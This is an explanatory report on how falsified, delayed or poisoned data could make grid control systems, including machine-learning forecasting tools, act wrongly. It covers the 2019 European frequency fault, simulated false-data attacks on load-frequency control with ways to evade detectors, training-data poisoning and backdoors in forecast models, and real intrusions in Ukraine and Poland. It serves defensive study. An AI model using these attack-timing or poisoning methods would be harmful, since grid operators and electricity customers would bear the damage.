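# Cyberattacks on the data that feeds AI control of power grids, and how they could cause operational failure

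## How grid data becomes a control action, and where AI takes part

An electric power grid joins power stations to customers through transmission lines, transformers and local distribution wires. Grid operators, which run the high-voltage part, constantly measure it, forecast what it will need and send instructions to generators and switches. Computers do most of the work of turning measurements into instructions. An attacker who alters, delays or deletes the data those computers receive can make the operator's own systems issue the wrong instruction, without touching the power equipment. Operators are now adding artificial intelligence, mostly machine learning, in which software fits its rules to stored data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Attackers can therefore target the stored data too.

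### Why the grid has to balance from second to second

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators must produce what customers consume (plus losses) at every moment. Any mismatch first comes out of the spinning mass of the generators. When demand exceeds supply the machines slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls with them. The nominal frequency is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. Just after a disturbance, frequency changes at roughly

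$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

where $f_0$ is the nominal frequency, $\Delta P$ is supply minus demand, $S$ is the combined rating of the running generators, and $H$ is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the machines could deliver their full rating from stored motion alone. Take an invented but ordinary case: a 60 Hz grid with 50,000 megawatts (MW) of generators running and $H$ at 4 seconds. If it loses a 1,000 MW plant, frequency starts to fall at 0.15 Hz per second. Automatic load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to stop a collapse, begins near 59.5 Hz in much of North America. If nothing responded, the grid would get there in a little over three seconds.

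Losses of that size also happen on the demand side. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reported events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load dropped off the North American system within seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, issued its highest level of alert over them in May 2026. Losing demand raises the grid's frequency instead of lowering it, and the grid has to correct the change just as fast. Operators also cannot predict well when this will happen. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, NERC examined about 33,282 MW of working data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance.

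Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a single reading shows whether total supply matches total demand. To locate a problem, operators need voltages and line flows, which differ from place to place. Voltage sags where lines carry too much or where an area lacks reactive power, the part of the alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields without delivering energy. Flows show which lines are close to overheating.

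### What acts, from milliseconds to a day ahead

Several layers of control handle an imbalance, each slower than the one before. Protection relays, the fastest layer, are local devices that disconnect equipment when their own measurements pass a limit. They act within tens of milliseconds, without a command from the control centre. Generator governors act next, opening or closing the fuel or steam valve as frequency changes, which engineers call primary control. According to ENTSO-E's *Policy 1*, part of the European operators' rulebook, primary control is meant to stabilise frequency within seconds. It does not return frequency or the power exchanges between areas to their planned values.

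Secondary control does that job, mainly through load-frequency control (called automatic generation control in North America). A central computer calculates the area control error, or ACE, which combines the errors in an area's power exchanges and in frequency. It then adjusts selected generators until the ACE returns to zero. PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025), quoting NERC, puts secondary control in the "minutes" time frame, while EEPower's *Frequency Control in a Power System* gives 200 seconds, against 15 to 30 seconds for primary control. The computer typically sends new signals every few seconds, and the generators take minutes to finish responding, so a false input starts to affect generation well before its full effect shows.

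Dispatch is slower still. Every few minutes, software calculates how much each plant should produce to keep cost lowest without overloading any line. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) places economic dispatch under tertiary control, which frees up the reserves that secondary control has used. Operators commit plants a day ahead, meaning they choose which ones will run, because a large steam unit can need many hours to start.

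| Time scale | What acts | What it takes in | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of milliseconds | Protection relays | Current and voltage at the relay | None |
| Seconds | Governors, fast batteries | Frequency at the machine | None |
| Signals every few seconds, effect over minutes | Load-frequency control | Exchanges and frequency sent in from the field | None per signal; staff can suspend it |
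| Minutes | Dispatch software | Estimated state of the grid, offers, short-term forecasts | Staff supervise, but seldom approve each instruction |
| Day ahead | Plant commitment | Forecasts of demand, wind and sun; plant availability | Staff review the plan |

Slower control layers use data that has travelled further and passed through more computers. Relays and governors work from sensors a few metres away, while dispatch and commitment depend on thousands of remote readings and on forecasts built from years of records. An intruder in the control centre's data therefore cannot directly change what a relay measures, but may still be able to push the grid into a state in which the relay, working correctly, disconnects something important.

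### One measurement on its way to a command

At one end of a transmission line carrying 400 MW, instrument transformers scale the current and voltage down to levels electronics can handle, and a meter turns them into a power reading. A remote terminal unit, a small field computer in the substation, collects this reading and many others. Every few seconds, the control centre's supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system fetches the reading over fibre, radio or a telephone circuit. SCADA then converts the raw number to megawatts and attaches a quality flag.

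If the reading comes from a line that links two control areas, load-frequency control uses it almost as it arrives. Everything else first goes through state estimation, the calculation that turns many noisy measurements into one consistent picture of the grid's voltages and flows. A residual test then flags any measurement that differs too much from that picture. The result appears on the operator's screen and feeds both dispatch and the software that checks whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line or generator.

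Suppose the resulting value is 560 MW, and the line's limit is 500 MW. Dispatch lowers the output of a plant on one side of the line and raises the output of another on the far side, or an operator sends a switching command through SCADA to the field unit, which passes it to a breaker. If the true flow was 400 MW, each step worked as designed, and the action was wrong only because the value was wrong.

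The computers and networks along this live path are operational technology (OT), which monitors and drives physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber-defence agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, maps the path onto the levels of the standard Purdue model. Sensors are at level 0, field controllers and remote terminal units at level 1, and SCADA at level 2. The second path begins at the historian, which is at level 3.

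### The stored copy

SCADA routinely writes the 400 MW reading to a historian, a database of time-stamped readings, where it may stay for years. Later an analyst extracts the stored readings, joins them to weather and market records, removes values that look wrong, fills the gaps and splits the result into training and test sets. An algorithm fits a model to the training set. Once the model passes its tests, it goes into service on live data, and staff refit it periodically as newer records come in.

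The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid that carries about 90% of the state's demand, archives meter data, SCADA readings, readings from faster sensors called phasor measurement units, and market records that include data from outside vendors and market participants. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT acknowledges that much of this data is incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. The data sits on separate enterprise systems, often under a different department from the one that wants it.

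Some of the records come from outside the operator's network, so an attacker could insert false values without breaking into a control system. ERCOT points out that data not previously treated as sensitive may need stronger protection once a model uses it for critical decisions. A temperature archive once used only for annual reports, for example, becomes in effect part of the controls. A central store of operational data would help analysts, but CISA warns that it also helps an attacker plan a more precise physical effect.

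### Integrity, availability, evasion and poisoning

Data has integrity when the value that arrives is the value the sensor measured, and availability when it arrives in time to be useful. The false 560 MW is a failure of integrity. A missing reading is a failure of availability, but it can also lead to a failure of integrity, because software often fills the gap with the last good value, which becomes less accurate over time. False data injection means altering live measurements so that the control centre works from a wrong grid state.

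Machine learning adds two more terms, poisoning and evasion. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning as an attack during training, in which the attacker inserts or modifies some of the records used to build the model. Evasion happens after training. The attacker changes an input, keeping it close to the original by some measure of distance, so that the unchanged model produces the output the attacker wants.

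An attacker could use either method against a model that predicts tomorrow's demand from tomorrow's temperature. In an evasion attack, they shift the temperature feed down by two degrees on a hot day, and the forecast comes out low. In a poisoning attack, they lower the recorded demand for past hot afternoons in the archive. A model trained on that archive then underestimates demand on hot afternoons even when every live reading is accurate. Evasion works only while the attacker keeps falsifying inputs, but the error from poisoning lasts without further tampering until someone retrains the model on clean records.

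Poisoning can have two aims. One is what NIST calls an availability breakdown, which stops users from getting timely and reliable service from a model, for instance by corrupting enough training data to make its predictions useless. The other is an integrity violation, which makes the model produce the predictions the attacker chose. One version is a backdoor, which causes wrong outputs only when a particular pattern appears in the input. A useless model is probably less dangerous to a grid, because staff compare forecasts with actual demand every day and would soon notice the errors. A model that fails only on the hottest afternoon of the year could pass those checks until then.

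False data injection and evasion can look identical because both alter live data. Injection is meant to mislead the operator about the state of the grid, usually through state estimation, while evasion is meant to fool the rule a model has learned. A single false reading could do both if the model takes its inputs from the same feed.

NIST's classification covers only deliberate attacks, not accidental faults. But the grid responds to a wrong number in the same way whatever its origin, so accidents are good evidence of what false data can do, though little evidence of how easily an attacker could cause the same effects. ERCOT's market gives a mild example. When its staff investigated odd prices in the real-time market, they traced most of them to erroneous inputs to the dispatch software, from various sources. Some of these errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. Even without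 an attack, bad inputs passed through dispatch and affected the prices that generators and batteries respond to.

### Where machine learning is in use

Forecasting is the most established use of AI. Utilities already apply deep learning to load and weather forecasts, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, which also lists vegetation management, demand response (paying customers to shift their use) and the pooling of many small generators and batteries. ERCOT uses two forecasting tools. One predicts how much energy the batteries on its system hold, in total and for each battery, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads (big customers that can change their consumption at short notice). Both update every hour and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Each tool averages the predictions of seven different kinds of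 model, and a separate neural network gives an extra forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces errors specific to one model, but it helps much less against a false input or a corrupted archive that all seven share.

Anomaly detection is at an earlier stage. ERCOT looks for pricing errors with a rule-based system that it calls slow and error-prone. It is developing a replacement that runs statistical outlier tests and several machine-learning methods on dispatch inputs and prices. In early results, the new tool finds root causes faster. ERCOT's list of possible future uses also includes one closer to security, a model that characterises the normal readings from each source and flags those that do not fit.

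The standard method of calculating power flows is slow, so ERCOT has to limit how many scenarios it studies in real time. As of August 2025, its plan to cover more of them with machine learning was still a proposal. The paper describing that proposal lists voltage and frequency control by reinforcement learning, in which software finds a rule for acting by trial and error, only as a possible application for the industry.

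Automation is further along in batteries, because their owners can adopt it without waiting for the grid operator. Commercial software forecasts prices, submits bids and sets charging. Tesla markets one such platform, Autobidder, as autonomous, and it has run the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia. CISA says some modern field controllers also run small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state, and that vendors now build in models that predict grid frequency. Some of these devices may need an internet connection to work.

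AI assistants for control-room staff are mostly still being tested. According to a 2026 article on the science news site AZoM, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is evaluating tools from Amazon Web Services in a replica of a grid operations centre. The tools combine language models with explicit knowledge of physics, partly to reduce the risk that the models invent answers. The test cases include power shut-offs during wildfires and responses to cyber or physical attack. ERCOT imagines using language models to sift SCADA data in an emergency and recommend actions, up to and including load shedding.

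Grid operators have been cautious about AI. PJM, which runs the largest US grid by demand served, judged in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the technology's potential is enormous but will take time to realize. ERCOT calls adoption slow, partly because engineers hesitate to trust recommendations they cannot interpret. According to *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, utilities at a transatlantic meeting listed trusted data and validation among the conditions for going further with AI.

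### Tools that advise and tools that act

Some AI tools give a person a number or a recommendation and leave the decision to them, while others change something on the grid without anyone approving that particular change. ERCOT's two forecasting tools only advise. Staff use them on an internal web platform to spot and analyse problems. The anomaly detector also informs staff. The laboratory's assistants are meant to advise too, and Todd Hay, a researcher on the project, says the aim is to provide information that a person can use to make a decision. Battery trading software and models inside field controllers can act on their own.

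Most of the automation that acts on the high-voltage grid without human approval is older than machine learning. Relays follow settings an engineer chose, load-frequency control follows a formula, and dispatch solves an optimisation problem. A machine-learning forecast is hard to classify as either prediction or control when it feeds directly into such software. If a model's estimate of demand over the next half hour goes into dispatch automatically, it changes how much power plants generate, even though the model's designers would say it only predicts. Tracing the effect of false data therefore requires knowing who or what uses a model's output, and whether anyone looks at it first.

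There is pressure to remove human approval from grid control. Data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, and Hay argues that people cannot work at that speed and need automated tools. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and add that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. These positions are partly compatible because fast automation does not require AI. Relays already act without human approval, and engineers accept that because a relay is simple, local and easy to test. A fitted model that depends on remote data has none of those advantages, so the need for speed supports fast automation in general but only weakly supports using a learned model for it.

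Human review also requires a record of the AI system's decisions. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. That is one person's judgement from October 2026, not a survey result, though CISA also expects a solid audit trail for AI-driven decisions to be hard to produce. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reported a warning from New York officials that growing use of AI in utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure. After a bad control action, investigators have to determine whether a live input was falsified, the training data was poisoned or the model was simply wrong. Each calls for a different repair, and without the inputs the model used, investigators may be unable to tell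 which one is needed.

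## How one frozen measurement misled Europe's frequency control

In January 2019 a failed telecommunication line led load-frequency control in Germany to cut generation that the European grid needed, and the fault lasted almost two days. The failure was accidental, and the controller used a fixed formula, not AI. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a timeline detailed enough to show how the wrong measurement caused the control error.

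### The area control error

Continental Europe is one synchronous grid divided into control areas, and each area's controller works from its own ACE. ENTSO-E, in *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021), defines this, under a newer name, as

$$\text{ACE} = (P_{\text{measured}} - P_{\text{scheduled}}) + K\,(f - 50\ \text{Hz})$$

Here $P$ is the power the area exports to its neighbours, with imports counted as negative, and $f$ is the frequency. $K$, in megawatts per hertz, is the area's expected contribution to correcting a frequency error. A positive ACE means the area has a surplus, so the controller lowers generation, and it raises generation when a negative ACE indicates a shortage.

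Suppose an area plans to export 1,000 MW but exports 1,100 MW while the frequency is exactly 50 Hz. Its ACE is +100 MW, so its controller cuts generation by 100 MW. Now suppose the extra 100 MW is flowing because a plant in another area has failed, the frequency has dropped to 49.98 Hz, and this area's governors have raised output in response. With $K$ at 5,000 MW/Hz, the frequency term is −100 MW and the ACE is zero. The controller does not cut the extra 100 MW, and the area that lost the plant has to replace the lost generation. But when one area's inputs are wrong, its neighbours' controllers do not make up for the error, because their own ACE is zero.

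The formula also gives the size of the resulting frequency error. One area's exports are another's imports, so across the whole grid the measured exchanges add up to zero, and so do the schedules. The ACEs of all areas therefore add up to the total $K$ multiplied by the frequency error. If a faulty reading overstates one area's exports by $e$ megawatts, its controller brings the calculated ACE to zero and leaves the true ACE at $-e$. With every other area balanced, the frequency settles at

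$$\Delta f = -\frac{e}{K_{\text{total}}}$$

*Vulnerability Assessment of Load Frequency Control Considering Cyber Security* (2020) derives an offset of the same size for an attacker who adds a constant error to the loop. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) puts the total $K$ for continental Europe at about 27,000 MW/Hz, so an error of 1,000 MW should lower the frequency by about 37 millihertz (mHz). The 2021 document uses 30,000 MW/Hz, which gives a drop of 33 mHz.

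### Four frozen readings

At 13:25 on 9 January 2019, a telecommunication line failed between a substation at St. Peter in Austria and one at Simbach in Germany. It carried readings for four 220-kilovolt lines that link the Austrian grid to the area run by TenneT, a German grid operator. The equipment sent a new value only when the reading changed, so at the receiving end a failed connection looked the same as a steady power flow. The total for the four lines stayed at its last correct value, an export of 723 MW.

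TenneT's controller was supposed to have a main value and a backup for each line. For these four lines, equipment at the control centre had used a single incoming value for both, so the backup was frozen too. TenneT also sent the same figures to Amprion, the operator that runs the controller for Germany as a whole.

German wind farms were producing 34 gigawatts (GW) when the line failed. By 10 January their output had fallen as low as 4 GW, and power on the four lines had reversed, with Germany importing up to 330 MW from Austria. The controller still used an export of 723 MW, so it overstated exports by as much as 1,053 MW, which ENTSO-E rounds to 1,000. It responded to this false surplus by lowering generation until the calculated ACE reached zero, which left the area short of power by the amount of the overstatement.

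ENTSO-E reports that the slow frequency deviation averaged 30 mHz and reached 60 mHz at most. The average fits the formula, since the error began at zero and grew as the wind dropped. Clocks that keep time by counting the grid's cycles lost 70 seconds over the 44 hours, which corresponds to an average deviation of about 22 mHz. That is somewhat less than ENTSO-E's figure but still consistent with an error of several hundred megawatts. The maximum fits less well, because an error of 1,053 MW accounts for only about 39 mHz. A deviation of 60 mHz would need about 1,600 MW, so other imbalances probably contributed. ENTSO-E names one, a long-standing shortfall in the block formed by Serbia, Macedonia and Montenegro, but it averaged only 83 MW, or about 3 mHz.

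### Why the fault lasted 44 hours

TenneT's control room judged the area's balance by its area control error (ACE), which was calculated from the same false readings the controller used. The controller was holding that calculated ACE near zero, so it looked normal throughout.

Nobody noticed the deviation until 10:00 on 10 January, more than 20 hours after it began. The operators' procedure had no trigger for frequency deviations below 50 mHz. It did have a trigger based on clock drift, but staff did not have to act until the drift reached 20 seconds, or take additional measures until it reached 60. ENTSO-E later judged those limits too loose.

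Amprion and the Swiss operator Swissgrid, which coordinate the northern and southern halves of the grid, then added up the ACEs that all the operators were reporting. The sum was positive, which is impossible when the frequency is low, because the ACEs must add up to the total $K$ times the frequency error. They correctly concluded that at least one operator was feeding its controller false data, but they could not tell from the sum which one.

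At 17:00 Amprion asked TenneT to check the inputs to its controller. Staff found that the first and second values for the Austrian lines were identical and took this as confirmation that the inputs were correct. At 23:00 TenneT telephoned its neighbours and compared flows line by line. These matched because TenneT read out figures from other meters, not the frozen values in the controller. Its SCADA system had several independent readings of the same lines, and its state estimation had been correct all along. Staff did not compare the controller's inputs with those flows until the next morning, when they found the difference and corrected it at 09:37 on 11 January.

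It took about 20 hours to notice that something was wrong and almost 24 more to find out where. During that search, TenneT's own control centre already had the correct values.

### The evening of 10 January

The frozen readings alone would not have disconnected anyone, but they coincided with a disturbance that European operators see every day. Power is traded in fixed blocks, often an hour long, so many plants change output abruptly on the hour while demand changes smoothly. In the evening, as demand falls, plants can cut output faster than customers cut their use, and the frequency dips for some minutes. ENTSO-E's *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019), a public summary of the investigation, reports that these dips and spikes had become larger and more frequent.

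At 21:00 on 10 January planned exchanges changed by 3.3 GW for France, 2.4 GW for Switzerland and more than 2 GW each for Spain and Portugal. The frequency was already about 60 mHz low, and at 21:02 it reached 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation in continental Europe since 2006. France's automatic scheme for interrupting industrial customers then cut 1,250 MW of demand within five seconds and about 1,700 MW within thirty. Amprion manually disconnected another 124 MW four minutes later. The frequency recovered quickly, and the event never met the formal definition of an emergency. But ENTSO-E judged that the grid had used almost all of its primary reserve at the low point and could not have absorbed another large disturbance without disconnecting more customers.

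The slow deviation had used part of that reserve before the evening began. Europe keeps 3,000 MW of primary reserve, enough to cover its secured loss, the largest sudden loss of supply or demand that a grid is run to survive without disconnecting customers. Plants release all of it when the frequency is 200 mHz off. If they respond in proportion, a 60 mHz deviation uses about 900 MW.

The industry association Eurelectric disagreed with ENTSO-E about what was to blame. In a July 2019 presentation to a stakeholder committee, Eurelectric (2019) argued that the frozen readings were the actual cause and that the schedule changes had only made the problem worse. It was puzzled that the main recommendation concerned schedule changes, and worried that market participants would have to bear the cost. Both sides had an interest in where the blame fell, since Eurelectric represents companies that trade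 power and ENTSO-E represents the operators, including the one whose equipment failed.

By ENTSO-E's figures, the schedule change accounted for roughly 130 mHz of the 192 mHz deviation at the low point. A schedule change had also caused a large drop without frozen readings in February 2018, when the frequency fell 168 mHz at the top of an hour. Eurelectric still seems right about 10 January, since schedule changes happen daily and the frozen readings were what made that evening different. For assessing the risk from false data, the timing of the error matters more than the blame. The 1,000 MW error was too small on its own to push the frequency past the operators' 50 mHz threshold, but it contributed to load shedding because it reduced the margin just before a disturbance that an attacker could also predict from the timetable.

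### The checks operators adopted afterwards

ENTSO-E described the remedies in 2021. The first and second values for each line now have to come from different sources over different communication paths. The control system raises an alarm if a reading changes by less than a set amount over a period such as one minute. Other alarms go off if the controller's inputs do not match the state estimate, or if the flows into and out of a border substation do not add up to zero. The coordinating operators also get an alarm when grid time drifts by more than 6 seconds in 4 hours, which equals an average frequency deviation of about 20 mHz. Staff then work through common checklists.

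In 2019, the clocks lost 29 seconds between the start of the fault and when staff noticed it. That averages about 5.6 seconds per four hours, just under the new drift alarm's limit. Because the error was growing, the alarm would probably have sounded some hours before staff noticed, but not immediately. The comparison with the state estimate would have helped more, because it could have identified the faulty lines directly.

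These checks work better against accidents than attacks. Someone who can write to the data can add small fluctuations to avoid triggering the frozen-value alarm. Separate data paths protect better against attacks because the intruder then has to falsify two streams consistently.

### A bad input at one Florida plant

At 08:44 universal time on 11 January 2019, seven minutes after TenneT corrected its readings, a power plant in Florida began causing oscillations in the grid of eastern North America. The timing was a coincidence. This event was not an attack either, and it did not involve AI. According to NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), the cause was a bad connection on a transformer that measured voltage for a steam turbine's controls.

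The turbine's controls prevent overspeed by closing valves if the electrical output falls more than 20% below the power of the incoming steam. Because the voltage measurement was failing, the calculated output was far below the real one, and the valves closed. Steam power and electrical output then both fell towards zero, so the apparent mismatch disappeared, and a timer reopened the valves. The turbine picked up load, the mismatch reappeared, and the cycle repeated about every four seconds.

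The plant's output swung by about 200 MW at 0.25 Hz, which matched one of the grid's natural modes of oscillation. The swings spread through the whole Eastern Interconnection and were still about 50 MW in New England. They lasted 18 minutes, until the plant's superintendent shut the turbine down. Operators elsewhere had been searching for the source, but their hotline was out of service and they had to telephone one another individually. Some took generators off load-frequency control, which did not help. Operators confirmed the source only several hours after the oscillation stopped.

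As in Germany, the redundancy was only nominal. The plant's control computer took three power signals and required two of them to agree, but all three came from the same voltage transformer, so they failed together and gave the same wrong value. The protection relays used a different transformer and were unaffected. NERC recommended that turbine controls not depend on any single measurement.

The Florida fault did not pass through a control centre or a long-distance network. It made one machine's output swing, whereas the European fault lowered generation for hours. In both cases, controls working as designed spread the effect of a wrong input across an entire interconnected grid, and the backup was a copy of the faulty signal. A learned controller reading the same copies would have had no better information.

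### Deliberate falsification in simulations

In the European fault, the size of the error depended on the wind, but an attacker could choose it. The survey *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately caused the same kind of fault, with a larger error, by scaling or delaying the measurements that feed load-frequency control. The altered measurements indicated a false surplus, so the controller reduced generation, and the frequency fell until load shedding began.

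Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling and Mitigating Impact of False Data Injection Attacks*, studied how quickly an attacker could push a grid's frequency into an emergency, which they defined as a deviation of 0.5 Hz. They mainly used a simulated grid of 37 buses (the points where lines, plants and customers connect) in three control areas, with a total load of about 800 MW. They limited the attacker to changes of 5 MW per reading to avoid triggering data-quality checks. When the attacker controlled all 81 power-flow readings, the best sequence of false values caused an emergency in ten control cycles, or 40 seconds. When the attacker controlled fewer readings, but more than 65, it took under two minutes.

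The sequence was timed to mislead the controllers into lowering the frequency, then use their recovery to push it past the upper limit. None of 2,800 random sequences with the same limits breached the threshold in the same time, because the controllers corrected for them. The attacker therefore has to know how the particular grid responds, which Tan and colleagues argue is possible from intercepted readings and a few constants. If state estimation processes the data before the controller uses it, the attacker has to falsify dozens of readings so that they agree with each other. But if the controller uses the raw line readings, as TenneT's did, only the eight lines between areas matter, and in the simulation a few of them could be enough.

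Tan and colleagues also falsified frequency readings in a laboratory grid with a single 13.5-kilovolt-ampere generator. A model fitted to two minutes of data predicted the generator's response with an average error of 0.036 Hz. The team calculated that an optimal attack would take less than 30 seconds, but stopped short of damaging the equipment. The hardware test therefore supports the prediction method more than the attack itself.

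The 40-second figure may not apply to a large grid, mainly because of the grid's size. With the European $K$ of 27,000 MW/Hz, a constant error would have to reach 13,500 MW to shift the frequency by 0.5 Hz. A well-timed sequence of errors would need less, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would struggle to falsify enough sensors on a grid with hundreds of buses. They expect such an attacker to try to overload particular lines instead.

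The proposed defence relies on the operator being able to check frequency with its own sensor. The detector predicts the frequency from the reported changes in load and compares the prediction with the measured frequency. At the start of the simulated attack the two differed by 0.036 Hz, against a normal prediction error of about 0.001 Hz. The operator could then run the controller on frequency alone, or remove the suspect sensors and estimate the flows from the rest. The estimation becomes less reliable as the attack widens, failing 10% of the time with 30 of the 81 readings removed and 96% of the time with 44 removed. An attacker who had the detector's exact coefficients could evade it, so the operator would have to keep them secret.

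Later studies changed both the target and the detector. In *MISGUIDE* (2024), the attacker falsifies the load measurements that the controller uses, to trip at least one protection relay as soon as possible. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) added wide-area damping control, which uses fast synchronised readings from distant points to suppress slow swings like the one that began in Florida. In its simulated 39-bus grid, an attack on load-frequency control alone took more than 13 seconds to shift the frequency by 0.5 Hz. When the attacker could also falsify readings used by the voltage regulators and the damping control, it took about 6 seconds. The damping control had reduced ordinary oscillations by only about 10%, so it helped the attacker more than it normally helped stabilise the grid. The simulated load-frequency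 control appears to update once a second, faster than the two to four seconds typical in practice, so real attacks would probably take longer.

Haider and colleagues then replaced fixed alarm limits with limits that four machine-learning methods derived from normal operation. In their results, every attack still reached the 60.5 Hz relay setting, about 5 to 10 seconds later than before, although their abstract states that the new limits prevented relay trips. How tightly the limits fitted normal behaviour mattered more than which method set them. On the 39-bus grid, three simpler methods produced identical limits, while a neural network set looser ones that let the attacker do more cumulative damage. The simulated attacker knew the limits in advance, which is a demanding assumption, but a few seconds is still too little time for staff to respond, so the delay would help only if another automatic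 system used it.

*A Novel Model-Free Defense Scheme for Power Systems Stability Under Cyber Attacks* (Oshnoei, Peykarporsan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries to automate the response as well. The software continuously estimates what the frequency signal should be. When the received signal differs too much from the estimate, it blocks the signal and gives the controller the estimate instead. On a real-time simulator of a four-generator grid, this kept the frequency at its nominal value through ramps, pulses and random false data. But the simulated controller regulated only frequency and used no exchange readings, and the team left replay attacks, in which an intruder resends old values, for future work. The tests therefore did not cover errors like the frozen 723 MW of January 2019, which was an old value in an exchange reading.

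## What intruders in power systems have done to data and controls

The European and Florida faults were accidents, and the attacks on load-frequency control took place in simulators. Real intruders have mostly used more direct methods. In Ukraine and Poland, they sent their own commands, cut off measurements and wrecked the devices that carry both. Investigators found little sign that they falsified readings.

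### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine, hitting all three within half an hour. These were the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power cuts, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS.

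The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They got into the office networks by emailing malware-infected documents to staff, then stole passwords and used them to log in to the control networks through the companies' remote-access connections. Those connections apparently did not require two-factor authentication. Each of the three companies ran a different control system, so the intruders had to learn to operate all three.

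On the day of the attack, the intruders took over the operators' workstations, locked the staff out and opened breakers from the screens the staff normally used. E-ISAC and SANS estimated that at least 27 substations were taken offline and suspected that the true number was higher. It must be, because their own summary lists 30 disconnected substations at Kyivoblenergo, one of the companies. The intruders did not need to falsify any measurements. SCADA passed their commands on because they came from a genuine workstation with a valid login.

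The intruders also tried to slow the repair. They ran a wiper, a program that destroys data, on workstations and servers. They corrupted the firmware (built-in software) of the substation devices that translate network messages for field equipment, so the control centre could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers. At one or more of the companies they scheduled the backup power supplies to switch off, and they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. The operators changed to manual control and restored service within hours, but two months later all three companies were still running under constrained conditions.

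Much of this history depends on what staff remembered. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) draws on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations. The US team could not independently review the technical evidence, but the separate accounts supported each other. In 2021, the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

### Ukraine, 2016 and 2022

In December 2016 another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The intruders seem to have used software to do what people had done by hand a year earlier. The security company ESET says the malware, Industroyer, could communicate with power equipment in the equipment's own control protocols, and so issue switching commands without anyone at an operator's screen. The link between the malware and the outage is a little less certain than later retellings imply, since E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense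 Use Case No. 6* (2017) refers to the malware as "reportedly used" in the attack. ESET attributes the outages of both years to Sandworm, a group that researchers commonly identify with a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

Sandworm tried a new version of the Industroyer malware in April 2022. The group aimed to cause a blackout at a regional Ukrainian energy provider, according to CyOTE's *Industroyer2 and Wiper Malware Targeting Ukrainian Energy Provider 2022* (2025), part of a US programme on the security of industrial systems. Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped the attack.

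The next attempt succeeded with less specialised tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques* dates the break-in to June 2022 or earlier and the outage to 10 October. The intruders sent unauthorised commands from the utility's own SCADA system, according to MITRE's *2022 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2024). They relied largely on software already installed there, a method known as living off the land, which gives malware scanners little to find. The commands probably tripped substation breakers, according to *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023). That report comes from Mandiant, the Google-owned company that responded to the incident, and does not name the victim. Two days after the outage, the intruders released a wiper, apparently to hinder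 the investigation.

The outage coincided with mass missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, so engineers at the utility had an obvious explanation for it. Without a forensic investigation, the outage might have been recorded as war damage.

### Thirty silent wind and solar sites in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during a period of cold and snow, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar sites, two heat plants and a manufacturer. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, described most of what happened in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* a month later.

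Each wind or solar site feeds the distribution grid through an unmanned substation, where a remote terminal unit communicates with the distribution operator. The substation's firewall also served as the gateway for remote maintenance. At every site, anyone on the internet could reach that gateway, and logging in required only a password. Some firewalls had also had known flaws, in certain cases for long periods. CERT Polska says companies in the industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login may have given access to many of them. CERT Polska could not establish how the intruder got in, because the intruder had reset all the firewalls to factory settings and erased the logs.

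Once inside, the intruder went through the devices in order of network address, probably with a script. The intruder loaded corrupted firmware onto some remote terminal units, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on others. Most of these devices still had their default passwords. The intruder also wiped some local operator computers and gave the communication converters unreachable addresses, which slowed repairs.

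The distribution operators could no longer see or control the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating. Poland's transmission operator reported no effect on grid stability, and analyses indicated that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped at once. CERT Polska nonetheless judged that the intruder had enough access to disrupt generation. Researchers at the industrial security company Dragos, quoted by The Record, could not tell whether the intruder had tried to send operating commands or had only wanted to cut communications.

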